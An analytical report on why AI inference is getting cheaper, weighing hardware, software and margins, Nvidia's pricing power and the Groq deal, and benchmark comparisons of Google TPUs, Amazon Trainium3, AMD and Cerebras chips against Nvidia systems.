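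Hardware may also contribute more than this calculation suggests, because it measures performance per dollar in arithmetic, whereas the speed of generating text depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore came with about 1.8 times as much useful capacity. If arithmetic also became 1.3 times cheaper that year, hardware alone would have cut the cost of inference about 2.3-fold. That would account for between a third and a half of the total declines in the table. This is a rough upper estimate, since Li's figures cover a later period and do not measure cost. The best direct estimate of hardware's share is still about a fifth or less.

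*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes minus 0.9 per cent of the price decline to hardware, which is hard to believe when chips were clearly improving. It attributes 103.7 per cent to productivity, which it calculates as whatever its measured inputs cannot explain. The paper interprets this remainder as better software and model design, but it would also include the effect of lower profit margins.

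The split between software and margins is less certain than it looks in the table. Closed models may have become cheaper faster because their developers made more technical progress, not because they cut their margins. The software estimate also depends on counting only the best open-weight models. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the hardware estimate alone.

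### Whether longer reasoning is a lasting burden

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI progress increasingly depends on spending more every time someone uses a model. He thinks reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, helps mainly by letting the model make good use of much longer chains of reasoning. In one of his examples, reinforcement learning added about 1 per cent to the cost of training, but most of the improvement appeared only when the model wrote about 30 times as much for each answer. Unlike training, this extra writing costs money at every use.

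Ord also argues that developers cannot avoid this cost simply by doing more reinforcement learning. In charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, about half the gain. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times (100 × 100) as much reinforcement learning.

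In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer answers useful, and that the first users of a new capability may pay a lot for it. But it disputes that the cost will stay high. Models can reach the same result with fewer tokens, as on FrontierMath, and each token can come from a smaller model or a better chip. Suppose copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it. If costs fall tenfold a year, the job will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, it will still cost $2,000 after two years.

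The reply also questions the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts and there are few data points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one experiment, performance improved more than twice as steeply with a newer reinforcement learning method as with an older one, though the experiment used far less computing than OpenAI did.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions. Ord looks at what the best model costs at release, and Epoch AI looks at what the same capability costs later. A customer who always needs the best model can face high prices indefinitely, because an even more expensive model replaces each one that becomes cheap. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the era in which everyone had access to the same AI is over, and pointed to a new OpenAI subscription that cost ten times as much as the existing one. A customer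 satisfied with last year's quality can pay the lower price.

A rising cost per task is also less worrying if the tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute on the same task. An agent that does a week's work for $40 is a better bargain than one that does an hour's work for $2. But *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which summarises Ord's essays, reports his suggestion that the cost of agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If the longest task an agent could do doubled in length while its cost tripled, the cost per hour of human work replaced would rise by half.

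Roodman and Bye's later estimate of 13-fold a year supports Epoch AI's side for fixed test scores. There is no comparable price series for long projects, so the question remains open for them. Epoch AI acknowledges that models below a certain size may never become good general agents, and that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, the price of dependable work will fall more slowly than the price of a test score.

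### How much cheaper chips would help

If most of the decline comes from software, existing capabilities will keep getting cheaper even without better chips. Suppose the price of a capability is falling 13-fold a year, and better hardware contributes 1.4-fold of that. If hardware stopped improving, the price would still fall about ninefold a year, and a hundredfold reduction would take 25 months instead of 22. Even if better hardware contributed 2.3-fold, the price would still fall more than fivefold a year without that contribution.

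If a rival chip halved the cost of computing and sellers passed on the whole saving, prices would drop by the amount they ordinarily fall in about three months at a 13-fold annual decline, or five months at a 5.3-fold decline. The saving would matter a great deal to a company with a large computing bill, but it would rarely decide whether an existing capability eventually becomes affordable.

Hardware matters much more for the newest capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant, so roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending on inference. Software improvements can reduce that spending later, but they do little for a customer who wants the capability now. If the newest model needs ten times as many tokens per job, a 4.6-fold increase in capacity supports fewer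 than half as many jobs as before.

Software progress also depends on hardware. Developers need computing to test new methods, and they can distil a small model only after someone has trained a large one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. If that growth stopped, last year's capabilities could still become much cheaper, but developers would have fewer new ones to make cheap.

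## What Nvidia's margin adds to the cost

Nvidia's chips provide more than half of the world's AI computing. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and 74.8 per cent of that revenue was gross profit. Data-centre equipment brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue. After paying for research, marketing and administration, Nvidia had an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67 cents for every dollar of sales.

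### Two measures of market share

In August 2026, an article on Nvidia's competitors by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), put Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 90 per cent. Its share of computing power is much lower. Epoch AI's data put its share of installed AI compute near 65 per cent at the end of 2025, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gave about three-fifths in November.

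Prices explain part of the difference. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs and buys the chips from Broadcom, which does the detailed design and orders them from TSMC. Google therefore pays Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's, so the same amount of computing brings in fewer dollars of sales.

But prices can't explain the whole difference. For 65 per cent of the computing to bring in 90 per cent of the sales, Nvidia would have to charge nearly five times as much as its rivals for the same computing. Nvidia charges about four times what its chips cost to make, so rivals with similar production costs would be selling at a loss. The 90 per cent figure presumably leaves out many of the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use. It shows how little choice an ordinary buyer has, but the 65 per cent figure is a better guide to how much AI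 depends on Nvidia.

### Why customers pay so much

CUDA is the software that programmers use to run their code on Nvidia's chips. The first chip to support it came out in 2006, and Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that later generations added features without changing how people program them. Many companies therefore have years of work invested in CUDA. To switch to another maker's chips, they must rewrite and retune the parts of their software that depend on CUDA.

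Suppose rewriting software for new chips costs $50 million, and the chips would cut a company's computing bill by 25 per cent. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing would recover the cost in about ten weeks, but one that spends $10 million would need 20 years. Leaving CUDA is therefore much harder to justify for small customers than for large ones. Anthropic already runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Peake. Coding agents may make it easier still to leave CUDA by making software cheaper to rewrite.

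Nvidia also sells the NVLink connections that make the 72 chips in a rack work almost like one large chip. This matters because network delay limits how fast a big model can answer. Blackwood (2026) writes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that cloud companies now compare complete systems, including their networking, power and cooling, so a rival needs more than a good chip. Selling systems also gives Nvidia more to charge for. Epoch AI puts the price of a B200 chip at $30,000 to $40,000 on its own, and at roughly $40,000 to $50,000 per chip in a full rack. Nvidia has also started to open its racks to other companies' custom chips, working with the chip designer MediaTek, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). It can then earn money from the rack even if a different chip does the computing.

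A competitor also needs someone to make its chips, and Nvidia has reserved a great deal of factory and memory capacity. Its commitments to suppliers have reached $390 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The previous figure was $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Memory alone accounted for $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Nvidia spent about $29 billion making its products in the latest quarter, so $390 billion would cover more than three years of production at that rate. It expects to use the capacity faster, as it forecasts 75 per cent growth in sales for the financial year ending in January 2028, according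 to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. It raised the forecast from 70 per cent within days of the resignation of its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Nvidia now releases a new or improved design every year, up from about one every two years between 2018 and 2024, so delays badly hurt competitors. For example, a rival might plan a chip with 30 per cent better performance per dollar than Nvidia's current one, while Nvidia improves its own by 40 per cent a year. If the rival's chip arrives a year late, it will be 7 per cent worse than what Nvidia is selling by then. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale.

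Nvidia also helps some customers pay. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which implies about $150 billion for customers. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the investor Tunguz (2026) divides Nvidia's data-centre sales into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from smaller cloud companies and AI developers. Tunguz describes the hyperscalers as developing their own chips, and the second group as having no such plans and needing Nvidia's financial support. This is too simple, because the second group also includes ordinary businesses, and 财联社 reports that OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom. Tunguz adds that the second group's share of sales fell from 45.3 to 44.1 per cent as Nvidia tightened its financing terms, but a change of about one percentage point in a single quarter is weak evidence that the terms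 were the cause.

### The Groq deal

On 24 December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion for technology and staff from Groq, a start-up whose chips generate AI responses unusually fast. *NVIDIA strikes $20 billion licensing deal for Groq AI technology* reports that Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence to Groq's designs for inference chips and hired Groq's chief executive, president and other employees. Groq remained nominally independent under its former finance chief.

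The deal gave Nvidia a new kind of inference chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia confirms $20 billion Groq deal to bolster AI inference dominance* argues that it also kept Groq's technology from AMD, Intel and the hyperscalers, any of which could have used it to compete. In a March letter, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the deal would give Nvidia all of Groq's assets and seemed designed to avoid scrutiny by competition regulators. In September, Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which puts the price at $17 billion, relayed a New York Times report that the Justice Department was investigating the same question. Nvidia replied that the deal rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers.

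Nvidia had a strong financial reason to remove a competitor, whether or not that was its aim. Its data-centre sales run at about $430 billion a year. If competition from Groq had forced it to cut prices by 1 per cent, it would have lost $4.3 billion a year, or more than $20 billion over five years. At its current rate of profit, Nvidia earns $20 billion in less than a month.

Other companies can in principle still license Groq's designs, but many of the people who know how to develop them now work for Nvidia. Nvidia still has competition in inference. Cerebras, another maker of very fast chips, serves models for OpenAI, and 财联社 cites a count of about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. But more of them may follow Groq, because a start-up's investors may prefer a quick sale to Nvidia over years of competing with it. High prices for start-ups could therefore attract many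 new designs without producing a lasting rival.

### What a lower margin would save

If a chip costs c to make and its seller has a gross margin of m, its price is

c / (1 − m)

At a margin of 75 per cent, a chip sells for four times what it costs to make. At 50 per cent it sells for twice the cost, so this fall in margin halves the price. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so it would sell for about $25,600 at the higher margin and $12,800 at the lower one. In 2024 Huang gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a margin of about 79 to 84 per cent on that chip.

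Inference becomes cheaper by a smaller percentage, because the operator also pays for other equipment, the building and power. If chips make up a share s of the total cost of ownership, and the margin falls from m₁ to m₂, the saving is

s × (1 − (1 − m₁) / (1 − m₂))

If chips make up half of the total cost and Nvidia's margin falls from 75 to 50 per cent, inference becomes 25 per cent cheaper.

The value of s depends on how much of the equipment carries Nvidia's margin. Servers, including their financing, account for about 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, a complete server with eight H100s costs 38 per cent more than the eight chips alone, so the chips are about 72 per cent of its price. If only the chips carried the margin, s would therefore be about 43 per cent. But Nvidia also profits from networking and other parts of its racks. If its full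 margin applied to everything in the servers and the network, s would be about 68 per cent, which is an upper limit because other companies make some of those parts.

The table also includes a margin of 55 per cent, because 财联社 puts Nvidia's margin about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's.

| What carries Nvidia's margin | Share of total cost | Saving at a 55% margin | Saving at a 50% margin |
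|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 43% | 19% | 22% |
| Simple assumption | 50% | 22% | 25% |
| Whole servers | 60% | 27% | 30% |
| Servers and network | 68% | 30% | 34% |

For a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $8.5 billion a year, a 22 per cent saving is worth about $1.9 billion a year. Nvidia could cut its prices by up to two-thirds without making an operating loss, if its sales volume and costs stayed the same. A two-thirds cut would make inference 29 to 45 per cent cheaper, so more than half of the cost would remain.

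These calculations assume that chips cost the same to make, but memory has become much more expensive. If Nvidia keeps its margin at 75 per cent, every extra dollar of production cost adds four dollars to the price. The H200, for instance, has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100. Epoch AI estimates that this adds about $1,000 to its production cost, which would raise its price by about $4,000.

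A lower margin therefore doesn't always mean cheaper chips. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71 to 72 per cent for the quarter ending in January 2027. If its prices and product mix stayed the same, this would mean that its costs had risen by about 14 per cent, and customers would save nothing. In August, Nvidia attributed the expected slight fall to memory prices and said that price rises and new products would bring the margin to 72 to 73 per cent in the following financial year, as reported in 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*. Both forecasts are far above the 50 per cent margin in the example.

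### Six weeks of ordinary progress

Roodman and Bye measured a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given capability. At that rate, the price drops by 25 per cent in about six weeks (ln(1/0.75) / ln(13), or 0.11 years) and by 34 per cent, the largest saving in the table, in about eight weeks. At the slower rate of 5.3-fold a year, a 25 per cent drop takes nine weeks. In Zhu's index for the whole market, where prices fall 1.7-fold a year, it takes more than six months.

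If a company can profitably automate a job only once the price has dropped by 90 per cent, it has to wait 47 weeks at the 13-fold rate, or 41 weeks with an additional 25 per cent saving.

However, the comparison understates the benefit of cheaper chips, because most of the 13-fold fall does not help a customer who needs the newest model. Cheaper chips lower the cost of every model on the day it comes out, and the cost of training. A developer whose computing costs 25 per cent less can buy a third more of it with the same budget, and use the extra to train a better model or serve more customers.

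The saving would also affect whether developers make money. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a 25 per cent reduction would have saved it about $2.5 billion, more than four times its operating loss of $567 million. That is an upper estimate, because Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, which do not carry Nvidia's margin. Cloud companies would save even more. If Nvidia's margin had been 50 per cent, its data-centre customers would have paid about $53 billion less for the same equipment in the latest quarter. Over a year, savings at that rate would be about as much as customers currently spend on generative AI.

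### A tax or a scarcity price

One view is that the margin works like a tax on AI. It raises the cost of computing for everyone who uses Nvidia's chips, so some projects that would be worthwhile at a lower price never happen. If computing became 25 per cent cheaper and operators passed on the whole saving, customers would use about 45 per cent more AI at a price elasticity of 1.3, or 22 per cent more at 0.7. On this view, regulators should protect competitors and block deals such as the one with Groq.

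The opposing view is that chips are expensive because there are too few of them. Suppose suppliers can make only one million accelerators this year, and buyers want one million at $40,000 each but two million at $20,000. If Nvidia halves its price from $40,000, the number of chips stays the same and half the demand goes unmet. A cloud company that gets some of the cheaper chips can still rent them out at the old rate, because other customers would pay it. It then takes the profit Nvidia gave up, and a token costs as much as before.

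Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI cites resale prices of $35,000 to $69,000 for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and puts Nvidia's own price at about $25,000 to $35,000. The highest resale price is probably not typical, and export rules made the H800 a special case, but some resellers evidently made a large profit. Anthropic's willingness to pay much more for computing at short notice also suggests a shortage. Memory makers are already taking some of Nvidia's margin, without any benefit to people who buy tokens.

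Nvidia is partly responsible for the shortage its rivals face, because it has reserved so much of the available supply. But large orders can also give suppliers the confidence to build more factories, and Nvidia has announced plans with Amkor, Ibiden and other manufacturers to expand production of the parts it needs. Some of Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments probably leads suppliers to add capacity they wouldn't otherwise have built, and some probably just takes capacity from competitors.

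A less convincing part of the scarcity view is the claim that Nvidia's margin pays for faster improvement. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include all of its research, were $9.2 billion in the latest quarter, or 8 per cent of revenue. It returned three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders in the same quarter. If it had sold the same products at half the price, it could still have paid for all of its research and made an operating profit of nearly $20 billion. High profits do, however, encourage other companies to design chips, and they allow Nvidia to make very large promises to suppliers.

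How much customers would gain from a lower Nvidia margin depends on supply. During a shortage, most of the savings would go to cloud companies or to the makers of memory and chips. Once supply catches up, competition between cloud companies should pass more of the savings on to developers and their customers. Prices have fallen before when supply improved. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's average price for H100s and H200s fell from about $30,700 in 2023, when buyers reportedly struggled to get them, to about $25,600 in 2025, when the newer Blackwell chips were also on sale. Companies that design their own accelerators don't have to wait for Nvidia to lower its prices, but they still need memory and a factory to make the chips.

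## Chips that compete with Nvidia, and what they save

Google, Amazon, AMD, Cerebras and Huawei all design accelerators that can replace Nvidia's for at least some work. In tests in autumn 2026, Google's and Amazon's chips often produced more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300). But Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system did far better than Amazon's chip. Lower costs for a chip's owner also do not always mean lower prices for its users.

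### How the designs differ

AMD's accelerators are the most similar to Nvidia's. Both companies make GPUs, which can run almost any calculation that splits into many parallel parts. For inference, the main difference is how many chips are connected by fast links. AMD's MI355X comes in servers of eight, while Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks connect 72 chips. This puts AMD at a disadvantage with large mixture-of-experts models, which run best when fast links connect all the chips that hold the experts. AMD's next system, which uses the MI455X, also connects 72 chips, and SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that AMD has promised benchmark results for it this year.

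Google designed the TPU for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. Its core is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip reads and writes memory less often. The grid works best when the model's matrices fill it. If the grid is 256 columns wide and a matrix is 300, the chip needs two passes and leaves about 41 per cent of the columns unused across the two. Each TPU also connects directly to neighbouring TPUs, in a larger grid whose opposite edges are joined. This lets Google link thousands of them without expensive central switches, but data for a distant chip has to pass through others.

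Amazon's Trainium3 also handles numbers in blocks and has separate circuits for moving data. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) found in *AWS Challenger* that the chip can use its full memory bandwidth even when moving small pieces of data, which Nvidia's GPUs cannot do. Up to 144 of these chips can work together in one system.

Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer, which other companies cut into dozens of accelerators. It has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second, about 6,000 times that of an H100. Fetching parameters, the step that slows down decode, therefore takes very little time, and a single customer gets answers extremely fast.

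But 44 gigabytes is very little memory. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese developer Z.ai, takes up 372 gigabytes even with 4-bit parameters. The parameters alone would fill more than eight wafers. A context of 142,000 tokens would take up nearly a quarter of another wafer, assuming about 70 kilobytes per token, which is what DeepSeek-V3 needs with 16-bit storage. Cerebras is therefore best for customers who will pay extra for speed, and less suitable for serving many long sessions cheaply.

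### Huawei and US export controls

Huawei's Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's mainly in China. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and in December 2024 it extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory. Because of these export controls, Huawei has gained customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but it has had to rely on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines.

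Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that it could do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but used about four times as much power. Each Ascend chip therefore did roughly a third as much arithmetic as a GB200 chip, and each unit of arithmetic took more than twice as much electricity. A Chinese company that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips may still find this worthwhile, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing.

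Companies elsewhere have less reason to buy Ascend chips, and the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could break American export rules. No independent figure for their performance per dollar is comparable with those for the American chips. SemiAnalysis plans to add Huawei's chips and Alibaba's PPU to its benchmark, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026).

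### Who can buy or rent each chip

For years, outsiders could use TPUs only through Google's cloud. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would consider selling them to customers including AI laboratories and financial firms. Google delivered the first TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). It had earned little from these sales by July and expected to earn more in 2027. Pichai also said that Google's first priority was to keep enough chips for its own models.

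Google had nearly 100 TPU customers by November, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). This probably includes many that only rent the chips. In 2027, Oracle will become the first rival cloud provider to offer TPUs, according to *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (Hale, 2026).

Amazon plans to follow Google by selling its Trainium chips outside its own cloud in 2027, according to its chief executive, Andy Jassy. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) argue in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that other chip sellers' large markups give Amazon a huge opportunity. They also describe a new version of the chip, Trainium3SR, which uses fast on-chip memory to generate answers quickly and so competes with Cerebras.

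| Chip | How customers can get it |
|---|---|
| Google TPU | Rent from Google; buy, since 2026; rent from Oracle from 2027 |
| Amazon Trainium | Rent from Amazon; buy from late 2027 |
| AMD GPUs | Buy in servers or rent from cloud companies |
| Cerebras | Buy a system, rent one, or pay per token |
| Huawei Ascend | Buy or rent, mainly in China |

A buyer can choose its own data centre and avoid paying a cloud company's profit. But it has to find power, run the machines and bear the loss if they become obsolete early, so buying mostly suits companies with large, steady needs.

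### Google's TPU against Blackwell servers

The first independent test of Google's seventh-generation TPU, also known as Ironwood or TPUv7, was in SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), published in September. The TPU delivered up to 50 per cent more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300, which means that a token cost up to a third less. The settings were the same for all the chips:

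- They ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 397 billion parameters.
- They used 8-bit numbers, a format known as FP8.
- The same chips read the input and wrote the answer, an arrangement called aggregated serving.
- The model predicted one token at a time instead of drafting several.

These settings make the comparison fair but leave out some of Nvidia's advantages. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers (FP4), which is faster but makes the answers somewhat worse. TPUv7 has no circuits for FP4, and SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's chips kept their lead when they used it. Google's next-generation inference chip, TPU 8i, has FP4 circuits.

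The B200 and B300 servers are also smaller than Nvidia's 72-chip racks. SemiAnalysis did compare TPUv7 with the GB300 rack, but called this "apples to bananas" because the rack used disaggregated serving and Google's software did not yet support it. In disaggregated serving, some chips process the input and others generate the answer, so an operator can tune each group for its own task. The September comparison therefore could not establish how the TPU compares with the rack.

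By November the TPU had caught up. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that, with disaggregated serving, TPUv7 beat the GB300 rack on Qwen3.5 at every response speed when both used FP8, and was about level with it when only the rack used FP4. These results come from a different and more realistic test, so they do not measure how much new software improved on the September result.

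### A benchmark made from real coding sessions

Older inference benchmarks send prompts of a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens of input for 1,000 tokens of output. An agent's requests get longer as a session goes on, because each includes the session's whole history. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark for agent workloads in August.

AgentX replays recorded coding sessions on each system. It sends the requests in their original order, with the growing history, the pauses while the agent runs a tool, and any helper agents the main agent starts. Faisal reports that the first set of recordings came from 393 Claude Code sessions that users had shared. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and 44 per cent of the sessions used helper agents.

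Almost all of that input is text the model has already processed. At best, an operator could reuse 99.2 per cent of a typical request, leaving about 1,100 new tokens to process. The result therefore depends heavily on how well a system stores contexts, moves them between machines, and sends each request to a machine that already has its history. SemiAnalysis still recommends fixed-length tests for comparing the chips themselves.

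The benchmark shows how many tokens each system produces per dollar of total cost of ownership at a range of response speeds. At least nine out of ten users get the stated speed or better, so an operator cannot use a good average to hide slow service.

### The TPU's results on four models

Shan and colleagues published TPUv7 results for four open-weight models on 5 November 2026.

| Model | Result for TPUv7, in tokens per dollar |
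|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Ahead of the GB300 in FP8; about level with the GB300 in FP4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.2 to 2.7 times as many as the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in FP8; behind Nvidia in FP4 |
| Kimi K3 | About level with the GB300; 1.15 to 2.5 times as many as the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
| Muse Spark Open | Competitive with Nvidia |

The TPU stored the parameters of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open in a 4-bit format, which reduces the time needed to fetch them even though the chip can't do 4-bit arithmetic. Muse Spark Open is a particularly useful test because Meta designed it with GPUs in mind.

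According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia responded quickly, setting engineers and AI agents to work nights and weekends on better software for the GB300. In its first new FP4 result for Qwen3.5, the GB300 still cost 1.64 times as much per token as the TPU over most of the range. That figure does not fit well with their statement that the two were level, though they may be describing different submissions or speeds. They think Nvidia could regain a slight lead in FP4, but not in FP8 for some models.

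### Trainium3's 2.28-fold lead

In Amazon's first AgentX results, submitted on 25 November, Trainium3 ran GLM-5.2/5.3 in FP4 with up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of the GB300. SemiAnalysis called the results an "official preview" that could still change. In their article two days later, Chen and colleagues wrote that Trainium3 beat every other accelerator except Vera Rubin at every response speed.

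Most of this lead comes from Trainium3's low cost. Faisal gives SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a hyperscaler pays to own and run each chip: $1.05 an hour for Trainium3, $1.50 for AMD's MI355X, $1.86 for the GB200, $2.26 for the B300 and $2.31 for the GB300. An hour on a GB300 therefore costs 2.2 times as much as an hour on Trainium3. Dividing Trainium3's lead per dollar by 2.2 gives its performance per chip:

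| Tokens per second for each user | Performance per dollar, GB300 = 1 | Performance per chip, GB300 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

At its best, a Trainium3 chip does only about 4 per cent more work than a GB300. This explains why EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) has 4 per cent in its headline but the 2.28-fold figure in its text. If the two chips cost the same per hour, the same work would cost about the same on either.

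Even so, matching the GB300 is impressive for Trainium3, whose memory can deliver 4.9 terabytes a second, compared with about 8 for the GB300. Trainium3 has about 35 per cent more memory bandwidth per dollar, which is not enough to explain a lead of 100 to 130 per cent. Amazon's software and design must also make better use of the hardware. SemiAnalysis gives much of the credit to how Amazon spreads the model's experts across many chips.

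Trainium3 takes longer than Nvidia's GB300 to start answering. At peak performance, nine out of ten requests received their first token within 1.8 seconds on the GB300, compared with 4.5 seconds on Trainium3. The median answer of 444 tokens takes 1.8 seconds to write at 250 tokens a second, so a user can wait longer for the first token than for the rest of the answer. A programmer watching the screen would notice the delay more than a company that runs agents overnight.

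The preview left out Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. In Nvidia's own results on the same dashboard, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. Amazon had therefore beaten a generation Nvidia was already replacing, although many customers will keep using Blackwell systems for years.

### Why "up to" figures can mislead

A figure such as "up to 2.28 times" applies at the response speed where one chip looks best. The ratio can become very large when the weaker system is close to its top speed. In one test on Nvidia's chips, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. A faster system that still had plenty of capacity at 260 would look many times cheaper per token at that speed, even if both systems cost about the same per token at 25.

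Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin cuts the cost per token by as much as 35 times compared with its Blackwell racks. Combining Vera Rubin's 3.3-fold lead over Trainium3 with Trainium3's lead over the GB300 gives a reduction of about 6.5 to 7.5 times. This calculation is rough because the speeds and models may differ, but a typical buyer should expect a reduction much closer to seven times than to 35.

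AMD's results show how much depends on the model and the software:

- On GLM 5.3, Nvidia was up to five times cheaper per token at 150 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*.
- On Qwen3.5, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* found that Nvidia did more than 20 times better at 90 tokens a second, with both companies' chips using the serving program SGLang.
- On Kimi K3, the MI355X beat the GB300 rack per dollar when complete answers took 40 to 60 seconds, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports. AMD used its own serving program, ATOM, for this test.

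The MI355X would have to cost its owner 30 cents an hour instead of $1.50 to close a fivefold gap. SemiAnalysis concludes that even free AMD chips would not close the gap at that speed, because the owner would still have to pay for the rest of the data centre. Yet the same chip comes out ahead in part of the Kimi K3 test, so AMD's main problem seems to be its software. AMD's results are therefore likely to change quickly.

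The ranking of Nvidia's own products also varies by model. On MiniMax M3, Nvidia's eight-chip B200 and B300 servers outperformed its 72-chip racks per dollar, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*. The program that directs requests within the rack could become a bottleneck, and nobody had yet tuned the software to spread this model across so many chips.

The Trainium3 figures use a hyperscaler's cost of owning the chip, while the main TPU figures use the price an outside customer pays. Google's own cost per token is presumably lower than the published figures, and a customer who rents Trainium3 will pay more than $1.05 an hour. Trainium3's 2.28-fold lead over the GB300 and the TPU's leads of up to 2.7-fold therefore don't show which of the two chips is cheaper.

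The chip makers also help with these tests. Amazon submitted its own results and checked some of SemiAnalysis's experiments, and software companies submitted some of the TPU results. This help is reasonable because it helps avoid comparing badly tuned chips, but an ordinary company may not get the same performance.

### Large customers

Anthropic is the best evidence that a leading developer does not have to depend on Nvidia. It runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training, buying about 400,000 and renting 600,000. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve customers and to generate the attempts its models learn from in reinforcement learning.

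Google, Amazon and Broadcom, the companies behind these two chips, account for about three-quarters of the $518 billion in commitments that Anthropic had listed by September. Some of that money may pay for Nvidia chips in Google's and Amazon's clouds, so three-quarters is an upper estimate of the share that goes to Nvidia's rivals. Anthropic can also move work between suppliers when one runs short or raises its prices, which a company with software for only one kind of chip cannot do.

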